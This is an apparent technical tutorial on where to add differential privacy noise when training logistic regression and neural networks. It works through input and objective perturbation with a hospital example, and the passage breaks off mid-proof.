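# Five places to add differential privacy noise when training logistic regression and neural networks

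## Differential privacy, logistic regression and the five places for noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing the results of a computation on personal data. It limits how much any one person's record can influence the output by adding random noise to the computation. Researchers first developed it for databases, where an analyst might ask for the average hospital bill. Machine learning researchers adopted it because a trained model is also computed from data and can reveal information about that data. For example, an attacker who can only send queries to a model can sometimes tell whether a given person's record was in its training set. This is called a membership inference attack.

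A developer who wants a private model can add noise in five places: the training records, the function that training minimises, the individual steps of training, the finished weights, or the model's answers. The formal guarantee looks much the same in each case, but the choice affects what the guarantee covers, how much accuracy the model loses, and which assumptions the model must satisfy. Logistic regression, a simple and old classification method, satisfies these assumptions, but neural networks violate several of them.

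### The definition

Take a randomised procedure A, which could be a noisy average or an entire training run. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning that one of them is the other plus a single record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Either dataset can play the role of D, so the bound works in both directions. At ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65. Leaving δ aside, someone who starts out 50% sure that Anna's record is in the data can be at most 62% sure after seeing the result. At ε = 10 the limit rises to 99.995%, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Yet *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical survey from Google, reports that values up to 10 are usually accepted in deep learning, while ordinary database statistics stay below 1.

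δ allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. In the worst case, a procedure could, with probability δ, produce an output that can occur only when a particular person's record is present, which would identify that person. With n records, the expected number of people exposed this way is δn, so the standard advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. Common mechanisms avoid this worst case. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee holds for any δ above zero, however small, if ε is large enough, so there is no small chance of completely exposing a record.

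The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Some papers, including *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009), define neighbours by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one. If a sum is taken over numbers between −1 and 1, adding or removing a record changes it by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε, and it needs roughly twice the noise.

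The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether a record means a person or a single training example. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case where each user may contribute up to 20 training examples and the trainer guarantees ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. The guarantee for each user is then ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

Differential privacy still lets a model learn facts about the population, without which the model would be useless. A model that learns the link between smoking and cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who never gave anyone their data.

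### Sensitivity and the two kinds of noise

The amount of noise needed to hide one record depends on how much that record can change the result. The sensitivity Δ of a quantity is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets, taken over all possible datasets and not just the actual one. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes has infinite sensitivity if incomes have no upper limit, so the analyst has to clip each income to some maximum first. Lowering that maximum reduces the noise required but distorts the sum more.

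There are two ways to measure the change in a list of numbers. The ℓ₁ sensitivity adds up the absolute changes in all the numbers, and the ℓ₂ sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the vector of changes. The ℓ₂ sensitivity is never larger than the ℓ₁ sensitivity, and it can be much smaller when the list is long.

The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each number in the answer, with density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where the scale b is the ℓ₁ sensitivity Δ divided by ε. Changing one record shifts the true answer by at most Δ in ℓ₁ norm, so the density of the noisy answer at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

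Gaussian noise goes by the ℓ₂ sensitivity. In the classical form, each number receives independent noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1

Gaussian noise needs a nonzero δ because the ratio between two bell curves with slightly different centres grows without limit towards the tails. Results so far out in the tails are rare, and δ allows for them.

The condition that ε be below 1 is easy to skip over, and people do. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the formula cannot carry on past a bounded range, because at large ε the noise has to be at least Δ/√(2ε), and this shrinks more slowly than 1/ε. They also gave an exact test. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

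Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, which is within the range used in deep learning, the classical formula gives σ ≈ 0.48 for sensitivity 1. The exact test puts the true δ at about 0.000023, more than twice the value the trainer would report. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that any formula that simply divides by ε eventually fails this way as ε grows, and lists many published papers that used the classical formula where it does not hold.

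### Adding up costs, and what comes free

Every release from the same data adds to the privacy loss. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. The privacy budget is the maximum total allowed.

Adding up the ε of each release gives a loose bound on the total privacy loss when there are many small releases. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) gives a tighter rule, advanced composition, under which k releases at ε each have a total ε of ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1), for a small extra δ. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, addition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition gives about 1.62 at δ = 0.00001. Training a model can take thousands of steps, so much of the practical progress in private learning has come from better accounting of this kind.

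If each release uses a separate part of the data, with no record in two parts, the total privacy loss is the largest loss from any single release, not the sum.

Once a result is differentially private, no post-processing can make it less private unless it uses the original data again. This holds however clever an attacker is and whatever else they know. Models trained on a private dataset are therefore private, as are weights computed from private gradients and predictions made from private weights. The choice between the five places for noise is largely a choice of where in this chain to add it.

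### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers called features. For one record, x is the list of features and y is the label (+1 or −1). The model has one weight per feature, and w is the list of weights. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products to get w·x, and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

For each record the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). It is 0.69 when the model is undecided, 0.13 when the score w·x is 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction. Training looks for the weights that minimise

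J(w) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (Λ/2)·‖w‖²

The sum over the records is the empirical risk. The second term, the ridge penalty, discourages large weights, and Λ sets its strength. Many papers, including those by Chaudhuri and colleagues and by Jayaraman and Evans, divide the sum by n and write the penalty with a smaller weight λ. Both forms have the same minimiser if Λ = nλ. The sum form suits add-or-remove neighbours better, because an extra record adds one term and leaves the others unchanged, whereas in an average it also changes the weight on every other record's loss.

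Four properties of this objective carry the privacy proofs.

It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It therefore has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

With the ridge penalty it is also strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. In symbols, J is Λ-strongly convex if, for any two weight vectors v and w and any t between 0 and 1,

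J(tv + (1−t)w) ≤ t·J(v) + (1−t)·J(w) − (Λ/2)·t(1−t)·‖v − w‖²

Such a function has exactly one minimum. The logistic loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because it flattens out as the score grows. If some set of weights separates the two labels perfectly, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum. Adding the penalty ensures that a single minimum exists.

The loss on one record is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its gradient with respect to the weights has length at most L. For logistic loss, the gradient is the feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so L = 1 if no feature vector is longer than 1.

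The loss is also smooth with constant β, an upper bound on how fast its slope can change. The curvature of ln(1 + e^(−z)) peaks at 1/4, when z = 0, so β = 1/4 for feature vectors of length at most 1. If the vectors could be as long as R, the bound on the slope would be R and β would be R²/4. This is why papers on private logistic regression nearly always begin by scaling or clipping the features.

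An exact minimiser of J is not differentially private for any finite ε. Training without randomness always returns the same weights for the same data. If one extra record changes those weights at all, the probability of getting the original weights drops from 1 to 0, and no finite factor e^ε can bound that change. Differentially private training therefore needs some randomness.

### What a neural network changes

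A neural network passes its features through several layers of weights, which breaks two of the properties above, convexity and a bounded slope. The smallest example has one feature and two weights, u and v, with the score u·v·x. The pair (−u, −v) gives the same predictions as (u, v), so there are at least two best solutions. Halfway between them is the model with both weights at zero, which gives every record a score of zero, so the objective is not convex. The slope with respect to v is proportional to u, which has no limit, so the slope is unbounded too. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, with many minima and no known bound on how steep one record's loss can be, and training usually stops well short of any exact minimum. Proofs that depend on a single minimum or a known slope therefore do not carry over, and trainers have to limit each record's influence by clipping its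 gradient.

### The five places

Training and using a classifier takes the same steps for both kinds of model, and each step offers a place for noise:

1. Collect the training records. Input perturbation puts noise on the records.
2. Write down the objective. Objective perturbation adds a random term to it.
3. Minimise it, by working out the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and moving the weights a little the opposite way, many times over. Gradient perturbation adds noise to every gradient.
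4. Return the final weights. Output perturbation adds noise to them.
5. Answer queries with the model. Prediction perturbation adds noise to the answers.

*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) marks all five places in one training procedure to compare them. Others, including Ponomareva and colleagues and *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy* (2025), count three places (data, training and predictions) because they group steps 2 to 4 under training.

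The places differ in who has to be trustworthy and in what can safely leave the building.

| Where the noise goes | Who sees the raw records | What may be public |
|---|---|---|
| Records, noised by each person | Nobody else | The noisy records, and every model and answer that comes from them |
| Records, replaced by synthetic ones | The curator who makes them | The synthetic records, and every model and answer that comes from them |
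| Objective | The trainer | The final weights and all answers |
| Gradient steps | The trainer | The weights after every step, and all answers |
| Weights | The trainer | The noisy final weights and all answers |
| Predictions | The trainer | A limited number of answers |

Input perturbation has two rows because it comes in two forms. If people add noise to their data before sharing it, the guarantee is local and, according to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, nobody needs to trust a central curator. In the other form, a central curator receives the true records and adds the noise later. The curator can also make synthetic records, which are artificial records drawn from a private statistical description of the real data.

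In objective perturbation, the random term added to the objective must stay secret. At the minimum, its gradient exactly cancels the gradient of the true objective, so anyone with both the weights and the random term could compute the true gradient at that point. The privacy proofs for objective and output perturbation cover only the final weights, so the intermediate weights must stay secret too. The usual proof for gradient perturbation covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, so it also covers every intermediate model, which follows from that sequence by post-processing.

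Prediction perturbation gives the narrowest protection. The model itself is not private, so whoever runs the server must keep it secure for as long as it exists. Each answer uses some of the privacy budget, so the number of answers is limited. The noise does not protect users' queries, since the guarantee covers only the training data.

Cryptography can reduce the need for a trusted trainer. In distributed differential privacy, each device adds a little noise, and a secure protocol reveals only the total. Ponomareva and colleagues report that where the local approach would need noise of size 1 on each of n devices, the distributed approach typically needs about 1/√n on each, or 0.01 for 10,000 devices. Computing on encrypted data can also reduce the need for trust, but NIST, the US standards agency, says it is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation in most cases.

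### A running example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It has n = 10,000 records with d = 20 features each, and it has scaled every feature vector to length at most 1, so L = 1 and β = 1/4. The model is logistic regression with ridge weight Λ = 100 on the summed objective, which is equivalent to λ = 0.01 on the averaged objective. The hospital wants ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 for adding or removing one patient's record. Then δn = 0.1, which is acceptable, though not by a wide margin.

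The penalty already limits the length of the trained weight vector w. With all weights at zero, the objective is 10,000 × ln 2, about 6,931, and the trained weights can't give a higher value. So (Λ/2)‖w‖² is at most 6,931, and ‖w‖ is at most about 11.8.

For a quantity of sensitivity 1, the classical Gaussian formula gives

σ = √(2 ln(125,000)) / 0.5 ≈ 9.69

on each number. The exact test of Balle and Wang allows σ ≈ 7.03 for the same guarantee, so the classical formula wastes more than a quarter of the noise. The example keeps 9.69 all the same, since anyone with a pocket calculator can check it.

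Laplace noise would do better for a single number with sensitivity 1, where its standard deviation is only 2.83. But for a vector of 20 numbers with ℓ₂ sensitivity 1, the ℓ₁ sensitivity can be as large as √20, about 4.47, and Laplace noise then needs a standard deviation of 12.6 on each number. For this ε and δ, Gaussian noise has the smaller standard deviation from 12 numbers upward.

The effect of noise with a σ of 9.69 depends on what it is added to. Added to each of the 20 feature totals over 10,000 patients, it shifts the average of a feature by about 0.001. Added directly to a weight vector of length at most 11.8, it would overwhelm the weights, because 20 such draws make a noise vector of length about 43. The required σ is proportional to the sensitivity, so a quantity that one patient can change by at most 0.1 needs a σ of only 0.969.

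## Input perturbation: noise on the training records

Input perturbation adds noise to the records before training, so the trainer can fit the model with ordinary software. In the local version, each person randomises their own record and hands over only the result, so the guarantee covers the noisy record and, by post-processing, everything anyone computes from it. In the central version, each record gets far less noise, and the main guarantee covers only the model trained on all the records together.

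### The local version

A local guarantee compares single records. The (ε, δ) bound has to hold whenever any other possible record takes the place of a patient's true one. The collector knows that the patient sent something, so the comparison is always a replacement. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 can lie a distance of 2 apart, so the sensitivity is 2. For the hospital, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the classical Gaussian formula gives

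σ = 2 · √(2 ln(125,000)) / 0.5 ≈ 19.4

on every feature. Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the same formula. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 20 features has entries of 1/√20, about 0.22, so the noise is almost 90 times the size of a typical feature.

This leaves the label unprotected, and whether a patient came back to hospital may be the most sensitive item in the record. The usual remedy is randomised response, in which the patient reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. The ε values for the features and the label add up. If the hospital splits its ε of 0.5 evenly between them, each patient reports the true label with a probability of only 56%, and the noise on the features doubles to 38.8.

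Protecting only the labels reduces accuracy much less than protecting the whole record. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that, under local privacy, the error falls faster with more data when only the labels need protection. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of private collaborative learning, points out that the guarantee then covers only the labels. The trainer sees every patient's features.

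Laplace noise is worse here. *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (Qin and Bai, 2026) gives the standard recipe for d features that each lie between a and b, which is to add Laplace noise of scale d(b − a)/ε to each feature. For 20 features between −1 and 1, at ε = 0.5, the scale is 80 and the standard deviation is 113. Laplace noise can greatly increase error even when it is added only to the inputs of a trained model. In *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), a linear regression with 16 inputs had an error of 0.069 on clean inputs and 17.6 under Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Reshaping the noise to suit the model cut the error to 1.05, still 15 times the error on clean inputs.

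### What 10,000 noisy records can recover

Suppose the hospital uses its whole privacy budget on the features and adds no noise to the labels, which makes the method look better than it is. Noise on individual records partly cancels in an average, so over 10,000 patients the noise on the mean of one feature shrinks by a factor of 100, from 19.4 to 0.19. That is still about as large as a typical feature. A curator who holds the true records and adds noise of 19.4 once, to the total, gets an error of about 0.0019 in the mean. To bring the error from per-record noise down to 0.01, the hospital would need about 3.8 million patients.

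Regression also requires estimates of how the features vary together, which are even harder to get. The noise adds σ², about 376, to a feature's average square, whose true value is around 0.05 at most. The hospital knows σ, so it can subtract the 376, but averaging over 10,000 records still leaves a random error of about 5.3, at least a hundred times the true value. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 113 million records.

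### The bias that more records do not remove

Noisy features also push the fit in a fixed direction. The reason is visible in the Taylor series of the logistic loss, which Kim, Yun and Jang (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Information*, use in a study of predictions from noisy measurements. Write z = y w·x for the score in the direction of the true label. Near z = 0,

ln(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192

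Noise u in the features changes the score by w·u. This change averages to zero, but its square averages to σ²‖w‖², so the z²/8 term adds about σ²‖w‖²/8 to the loss of each record. Over n records, this sums to a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = nσ²/4.

The hospital chose a ridge weight of 100, but this accidental penalty is about 940,000. It shrinks the fitted weight vector to a length of at most about 0.01, so the model gives every patient a probability within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. The model also ranks patients less well, because under so strong a penalty the weights are proportional to the sum of y·x over the noisy records, which ignores correlations between features. Adding patients doesn't reduce the penalty's effect, because the penalty grows in proportion to n.

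Dufraiche and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Flipped labels mix the true loss with the loss on the wrong label, and Gaussian noise on the features smooths the loss. The leading term of this smoothing is the one Christopher Bishop identified in 1995, when he showed that training with a little input noise acts like a ridge penalty.

In linear regression, the covariance of the noise determines its whole effect, because squared loss is quadratic. Kim and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, two noise distributions with the same variance can lead to different best achievable losses, and noise with a smaller variance can even lead to a larger loss. Logistic regression may also no longer be the right model, because the probability of a label given the noisy features generally doesn't follow a logistic curve for any choice of weights.

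Dufraiche and colleagues remove the bias by using a corrected loss whose average over the noise equals the true loss on the clean record. They then make a single pass of gradient descent over the data. For squared loss, the correction for feature noise is a negative ridge penalty that cancels the one that the noise adds. If the average loss is strongly convex and smooth, the squared distance to the best weights falls roughly as 1/n.

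The logistic loss does not satisfy their conditions. The proof allows the 2k-th derivative of the loss to grow like k! times a fixed number to the power k, but for the logistic loss it grows like (2k)!. Their experiments use the exponential loss e^(−z), which does satisfy the conditions. On two US census tasks with four features each and at least 669,000 people, at ε = 2, ordinary training on the noisy records converged to a worse model, while the corrected method came close to the model trained on clean data. Averaging the corrected models over many draws of the noise removed the remaining gap, so that gap was random scatter. The correction therefore replaces bias with extra variance, which would be large for a hospital with 10,000 patients, 20 features and ε = 0.5.

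Qin and Bai accept that many locally trained classifiers will be bad, and try to salvage them. When noise determines the direction of the weights, a classifier can easily do worse than chance, and reversing its answers then makes it better than chance. A separate group of people test each classifier on their own data and send back one randomised bit indicating whether it was right. Qin and Bai use these bits to estimate each classifier's accuracy, reverse the ones below 50%, and average them all, giving more weight to the better ones. This improved accuracy substantially on simulated and real data.

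### The central version

Having a trusted curator add the noise does not by itself reduce the amount needed. To publish its whole table with noise on every row, the hospital would still need σ ≈ 19.4, because replacing one patient can change that patient's row by 2 and the other rows do not mask the change.

Each row needs only a hundredth of the local noise when the only thing published is computed from a sum over all patients. Ten thousand independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.194 add up to a total with a standard deviation of 19.4, which is enough to hide one patient's share of the sum. The rows themselves have almost no protection at that noise level. By the exact test of Balle and Wang, the guarantee against anyone who saw them would be ε ≈ 96.

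Mixing the rows can provide part of the privacy protection. *Logistic Regression Model for Differentially-Private Matrix Masked Data* (Nghiem, Ding and Wu, 2024) studies a scheme that multiplies the table by a secret random matrix and adds noise, so each row the analyst sees is a noisy mixture of many patients' records. The scheme gives the same guarantee as the purely local method with less noise. The mixing preserves the column totals and the sums of squares and products, which are all that linear regression needs.

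Logistic regression needs more than that, and after mixing the labels are no longer 0 or 1. Nghiem and colleagues handle this by assuming that, within each label group, the features are normally distributed with the same covariance. The logistic weights are then the linear regression weights divided by the variance of the residuals. *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (Lev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter privacy analysis of a related scheme, which multiplies the data by a random Gaussian matrix, and uses that analysis to improve private linear regression.

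### Noise at home, a guarantee for the model

Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma (2017), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation*, designed a scheme in which each person adds the noise at home and the trained model still gets a central guarantee. It requires a loss that is quadratic in the weights:

ℓ(w) = ½(q·w)² − p·w + s

The vectors q and p and the number s depend only on the person's record. Each person sends q + u and p − r, where u and r are Gaussian noise vectors with variances σ_u²/n and σ_b²/n per coordinate.

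When the database adds up the losses, the r vectors sum to a single random vector b whose entries each have variance σ_b². This adds the term b·w to the objective, the same kind of random term that objective perturbation adds. The squares of the u vectors add up to nearly σ_u²‖w‖²/2, which is a ridge penalty. This penalty ruins the local fit, but it is useful here because the privacy proof for objective perturbation requires a minimum ridge penalty. The proof for input perturbation bounds the probability that the noise produces too small a penalty, adds that probability to δ, and then reuses the proof for objective perturbation.

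Fukuchi and colleagues apply the method to logistic regression but don't specify which quadratic replaces the logistic loss. The natural candidate is the start of the Taylor series above, which gives q = x/2, p = yx/2 and s = ln 2. The noise must then supply a ridge penalty of 2β/ε. For the hospital this is 1, or slightly more for a finite number of patients, compared with 940,000 in the local version. Each patient adds noise of just over 0.01 to the numbers in q and, if the slope bound L is 1, about 0.2 to the numbers in p.

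But the quadratic approximates the logistic loss poorly when predictions are confident. At a score of 4 in the right direction, the quadratic is 0.69, the same as for an undecided model, while the true loss is 0.02. Its slope can also exceed 1, reaching about 3.4 with a weight vector of length 11.8, and the noise on p then has to grow from 0.2 to 0.7.

The trained model is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to replacing one record. Each noisy record also has a local guarantee, but the local ε is of order √(nε), so the guarantee weakens as more people take part and each adds less noise. For the hospital, the paper's formula puts the local ε above 200. Even this is too low, because the formula applies the classical Gaussian mechanism far outside its valid range of ε < 1.

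People who want more protection can agree on a factor α between 0 and 1 and run the scheme with αε in place of ε. The model is then (αε, δ)-private, the local ε falls to order √(αnε), and the error rises to order 1/(αn). Jarin and Eshete mistakenly describe α as the learning rate. It only shrinks the privacy budget, and the scheme does not depend on how the trainer finds the minimum. To hold the local guarantee steady as n grows, α has to fall in proportion to 1/n, and the error bound then stops improving with more data.

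At α = 1 the expected excess risk, meaning how far the private model's average training loss lies above the minimum, is of order

‖ŵ‖·L·√(d ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

where ŵ is the non-private solution. This is the same order as for objective perturbation, although the detailed bound has two extra terms that come from the noise on q.

Fukuchi and colleagues compared input perturbation with objective perturbation using Gaussian noise and output perturbation using Laplace noise. They predicted income from 2000 US census records by linear and logistic regression, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, with training sets of 128 to about 2.1 million people. All the runs used δ = 0.01, so δn was about 21,000 for the largest training set, though it should be far below 1. The two Gaussian methods also had a weaker privacy requirement than output perturbation with Laplace noise, which doesn't need a δ. The experiments are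 therefore weak evidence about accuracy at the δ = 0.00001 that the hospital wants.

### A claim for non-convex losses

Neural networks do not have a quadratic loss, so the scheme of Fukuchi and colleagues does not apply to them. Kang, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Input Perturbation*, claim a guarantee that goes much further. They add Gaussian noise to the features, leave the labels alone, and train by ordinary gradient descent. They state that the final model is (ε, δ)-private if the loss has a bounded slope and is strongly convex, or if it satisfies a weaker requirement, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. A function ℓ with minimum value ℓ* satisfies it if there is some μ > 0 such that, for all weights w,

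‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(ℓ(w) − ℓ*)

So the further the loss is above its minimum, the steeper it must be, and the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. Every smooth, strongly convex function satisfies the condition, and so do some non-convex ones, such as x² + 3 sin²x. Even very small neural networks can violate it. In the two-weight network with the score u·v·x, the gradient is zero at u = v = 0, but the loss there is 0.69 per record, and other weights give a lower loss.

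The noise that Kang and colleagues call for has variance

σ² = c·L²·T·ln(1/δ) / (n(n − 1)ε²)

where T is the number of training steps and c is an unspecified constant. With c = 1 and 100 steps, the hospital would add noise of about 0.007 to each feature, nearly 3,000 times less than in the local version.

The proof depends on converting this noise into noise on the gradient. For a generalised linear model, the gradient on a noisy record x + z is the number yℓ′(y w·(x + z)) multiplied by the vector x + z, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss as a function of the score. Kang and colleagues write the average gradient as A + C·z, where C is the average of those numbers, and treat it as a Gaussian with a fixed centre. They then apply the privacy accounting that trainers use for noisy gradients. This step fails even for logistic regression, for several reasons.

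The noise is also inside ℓ′, so A and C both change with z and the gradient is not Gaussian. Pulling z out of the sum is valid only if every record receives the same noise vector, but then the trainer can subtract one noisy record from another and see the exact difference between two patients. If each record gets its own noise, the noise mostly cancels in the average gradient, leaving about 0.0001 on each number, while the Gaussian mechanism would need about 0.0019 to protect even one step.

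C can also be zero. It averages positive terms from one label and negative terms from the other, and training a logistic model with an unpenalised intercept drives this average to zero. The proof gives a lower bound for C, but treats the gap between the final loss and its minimum as a constant, even though training is meant to close that gap.

The proof also adds up the privacy losses of the T steps as if each step had fresh noise, but the trainer draws the noise only once, before training. Subtracting two gradients that share the same noise can cancel it and reveal the exact difference between the noiseless gradients.

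The proof doesn't cover neural networks with hidden layers, because it assumes a loss of the form ℓ(y w·x), and for such networks the privacy guarantee itself can fail. Suppose a hidden unit computes tanh of a weighted sum of the features, its weights are large, and every patient's features put its output firmly near +1 or −1. Noise of 0.007 will then practically never flip the output. The gradients of the later layers become almost exact functions of the true records, and replacing one patient with another whose output has the opposite sign shifts them by a fixed amount that the noise doesn't hide. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including this one. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition doesn't help, since it restricts the slope of the loss and not the way noise travels through the layers.

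Kang and colleagues report good accuracy for logistic regression and networks with one hidden layer. At ε between 0.01 and 0.25, on datasets of 41,000 to 70,000 records, their method roughly matched the better gradient and output perturbation methods and beat objective perturbation. Good accuracy is expected with so little noise and is not evidence of privacy. Jarin and Eshete, who used the formula for their deep networks, saw the leakage from input perturbation rise quickly from about ε = 1. For neural networks, only the local privacy proof holds. If the records carry the full noise of 19.4, post-processing covers anything a network does with them, but that much noise lowers accuracy.

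## Objective perturbation: a random term in the training objective

In the scheme of Fukuchi and colleagues, the noise that each person adds at home sums to a random term b·w in the training objective. Objective perturbation leaves the records alone and adds that term directly. The trainer, who holds the true records, draws a random vector b once, before training starts, and minimises

J(w) + b·w

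in place of J(w). The trainer then publishes the weights at the exact minimum and keeps b secret.

The noise b has to multiply the weights w, because adding a random constant to J would not move its minimum and the published weights would be the non-private ones. The term b·w moves the minimum in the direction of −b, and the shift is smaller when J has more curvature. If J is quadratic with curvature Λ in every direction, the minimum moves by exactly −b/Λ. Each extra record can add curvature while b stays the same size, so the error that the noise adds to the weights usually shrinks as the dataset grows.

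### The original algorithm

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed the method for logistic regression in 2008. Chaudhuri and colleagues later extended it to other linear classifiers and corrected an error in the earlier argument. Their privacy theorem assumes feature vectors of length at most 1 and a loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the score, with slope at most 1 and second derivative at most β. The penalty must be twice differentiable and strongly convex. Logistic loss with a ridge penalty meets these conditions with β = 1/4. The hinge loss of support vector machines has a kink, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. The lasso penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, does not meet the conditions on the penalty.

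On the summed objective, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + β/Λ).
2. If ε′ is positive, keep the ridge weight Λ. If not, raise it to β/(e^(ε/4) − 1) and set ε′ = ε/2.
3. Draw b with density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2). Its direction is then uniformly random, and its length follows a gamma distribution with mean 2d/ε′.
4. Publish the exact minimiser of J(w) + b·w.

The algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 for replacing one record. For the hospital, step 1 subtracts only 0.005 from ε, because the ridge weight of 100 is large compared with β. The vector b then has an average length of about 81, and each of its 20 entries has a standard deviation of 18.5. For adding or removing a record, the same argument requires only half the noise, a standard deviation of about 9.2 per entry. Step 2 would change the ridge weight only if the hospital had chosen one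 below about 0.9, and would then raise it to about 1.9.

### Gaussian noise

The gamma-distributed length grows in proportion to d, so the noise on each entry grows with roughly √d. In 2012 Kifer, Smith and Thakurta replaced this noise with independent Gaussian noise on each entry, at the price of a nonzero δ. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, state their result for adding or removing a record. The published minimiser is (ε, δ)-private if

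Λ ≥ 2β/ε and σ ≥ L·√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε

For the hospital, the first condition requires a ridge weight of at least 1, and the weight is already 100. The second condition gives σ ≈ 20.

How far the noise moves the weights depends on the curvature of the objective. With the ridge term's curvature of 100 alone, noise of 20 on an entry of b would move the corresponding weight by about 20/100 = 0.20. The data usually add more curvature. Each record adds at most 1/4 times the square of the feature, and that square is 1/20 when a vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 20 features. If the features are uncorrelated and most predictions are near 50%, 10,000 records add about 10,000 · 1/4 · 1/20 = 125. The total is then 225, and each weight moves by about 20/225 = 0.09.

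Over all 20 weights, the shift has length 0.9 with the ridge alone, or 0.4 with the data's curvature included. The training objective rises by at most dσ²/(2Λ) on average, a bound that appears in the analysis of Redberg and colleagues. For the hospital, the bound is about 40, or 0.004 per patient, compared with a loss of 0.69 per patient for a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5.

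With so few features, though, gamma noise is the better choice. It adds 9.2 per entry for the same ε and doesn't require a δ. The two recipes add the same amount of noise only at about 100 features.

### The privacy proof

The proof bounds how much one extra patient can change the probability of publishing a particular set of weights w. Let D be the hospital's data and D′ the same data plus one record (x, y). The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability densities at w under D and D′.

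At a minimum, the gradient is zero. If J is the objective on D, then ∇J(w) + b = 0, so

b = −∇J(w)

Anyone who knew both the data and the published weights could therefore work out the noise. The strong convexity assumption ensures that every b leads to exactly one w, and the exact minimisation assumption ensures that the gradient is zero. Without these assumptions, several noise vectors could lead to the same weights, or the same noise to several sets of weights.

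On D′, the extra record adds its gradient g to ∇J(w), so getting the same weights w requires the noise vector b − g instead of b. Telling whether the patient was in the data therefore means telling whether the trainer drew b or b − g.

The density of the weights differs from the density of the noise, because the map from b to w squeezes some regions of space and stretches others. The change-of-variables formula corrects for this with a determinant. The matrix of derivatives of b with respect to w, the Jacobian, is −H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at w. So

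p_D(w) / p_D′(w) = [p(b) / p(b − g)] · [det H / det H′]

where H′ is the corresponding matrix for D′.

#### The determinants

For logistic regression, the extra record adds ℓ″·xxᵀ to H, where ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss at the record's score. A standard identity gives

det H′ / det H = 1 + ℓ″ · xᵀH⁻¹x

Smoothness bounds the record's curvature by β, and the ridge penalty makes the curvature of J at least Λ in every direction. The ratio therefore lies between 1 and 1 + β/Λ. For the hospital it is at most 1.0025, which uses up 0.0025 of ε. Without the ridge penalty, the ratio would have no upper limit over all possible datasets, so the method needs the penalty for privacy as well as to prevent overfitting.

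When one record replaces another, Chaudhuri and colleagues allow for 2 ln(1 + β/Λ), one term for each record. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, show that one term is enough. The two datasets share n − 1 records, and adding either of the differing records to these raises the log determinant by between 0 and ln(1 + β/Λ). The two log determinants therefore differ by at most ln(1 + β/Λ).

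#### The noise densities

The bound L on the slope limits the length of g, so moving b by g changes the length of b by at most L. The gamma-type noise has density proportional to e^(−a‖b‖) for some a, so the ratio of densities is at most e^(aL), whatever direction g points in. Choosing a so that aL + ln(1 + β/Λ) = ε completes the proof for adding or removing a record.

With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

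‖g‖²/(2σ²) − b·g/σ²

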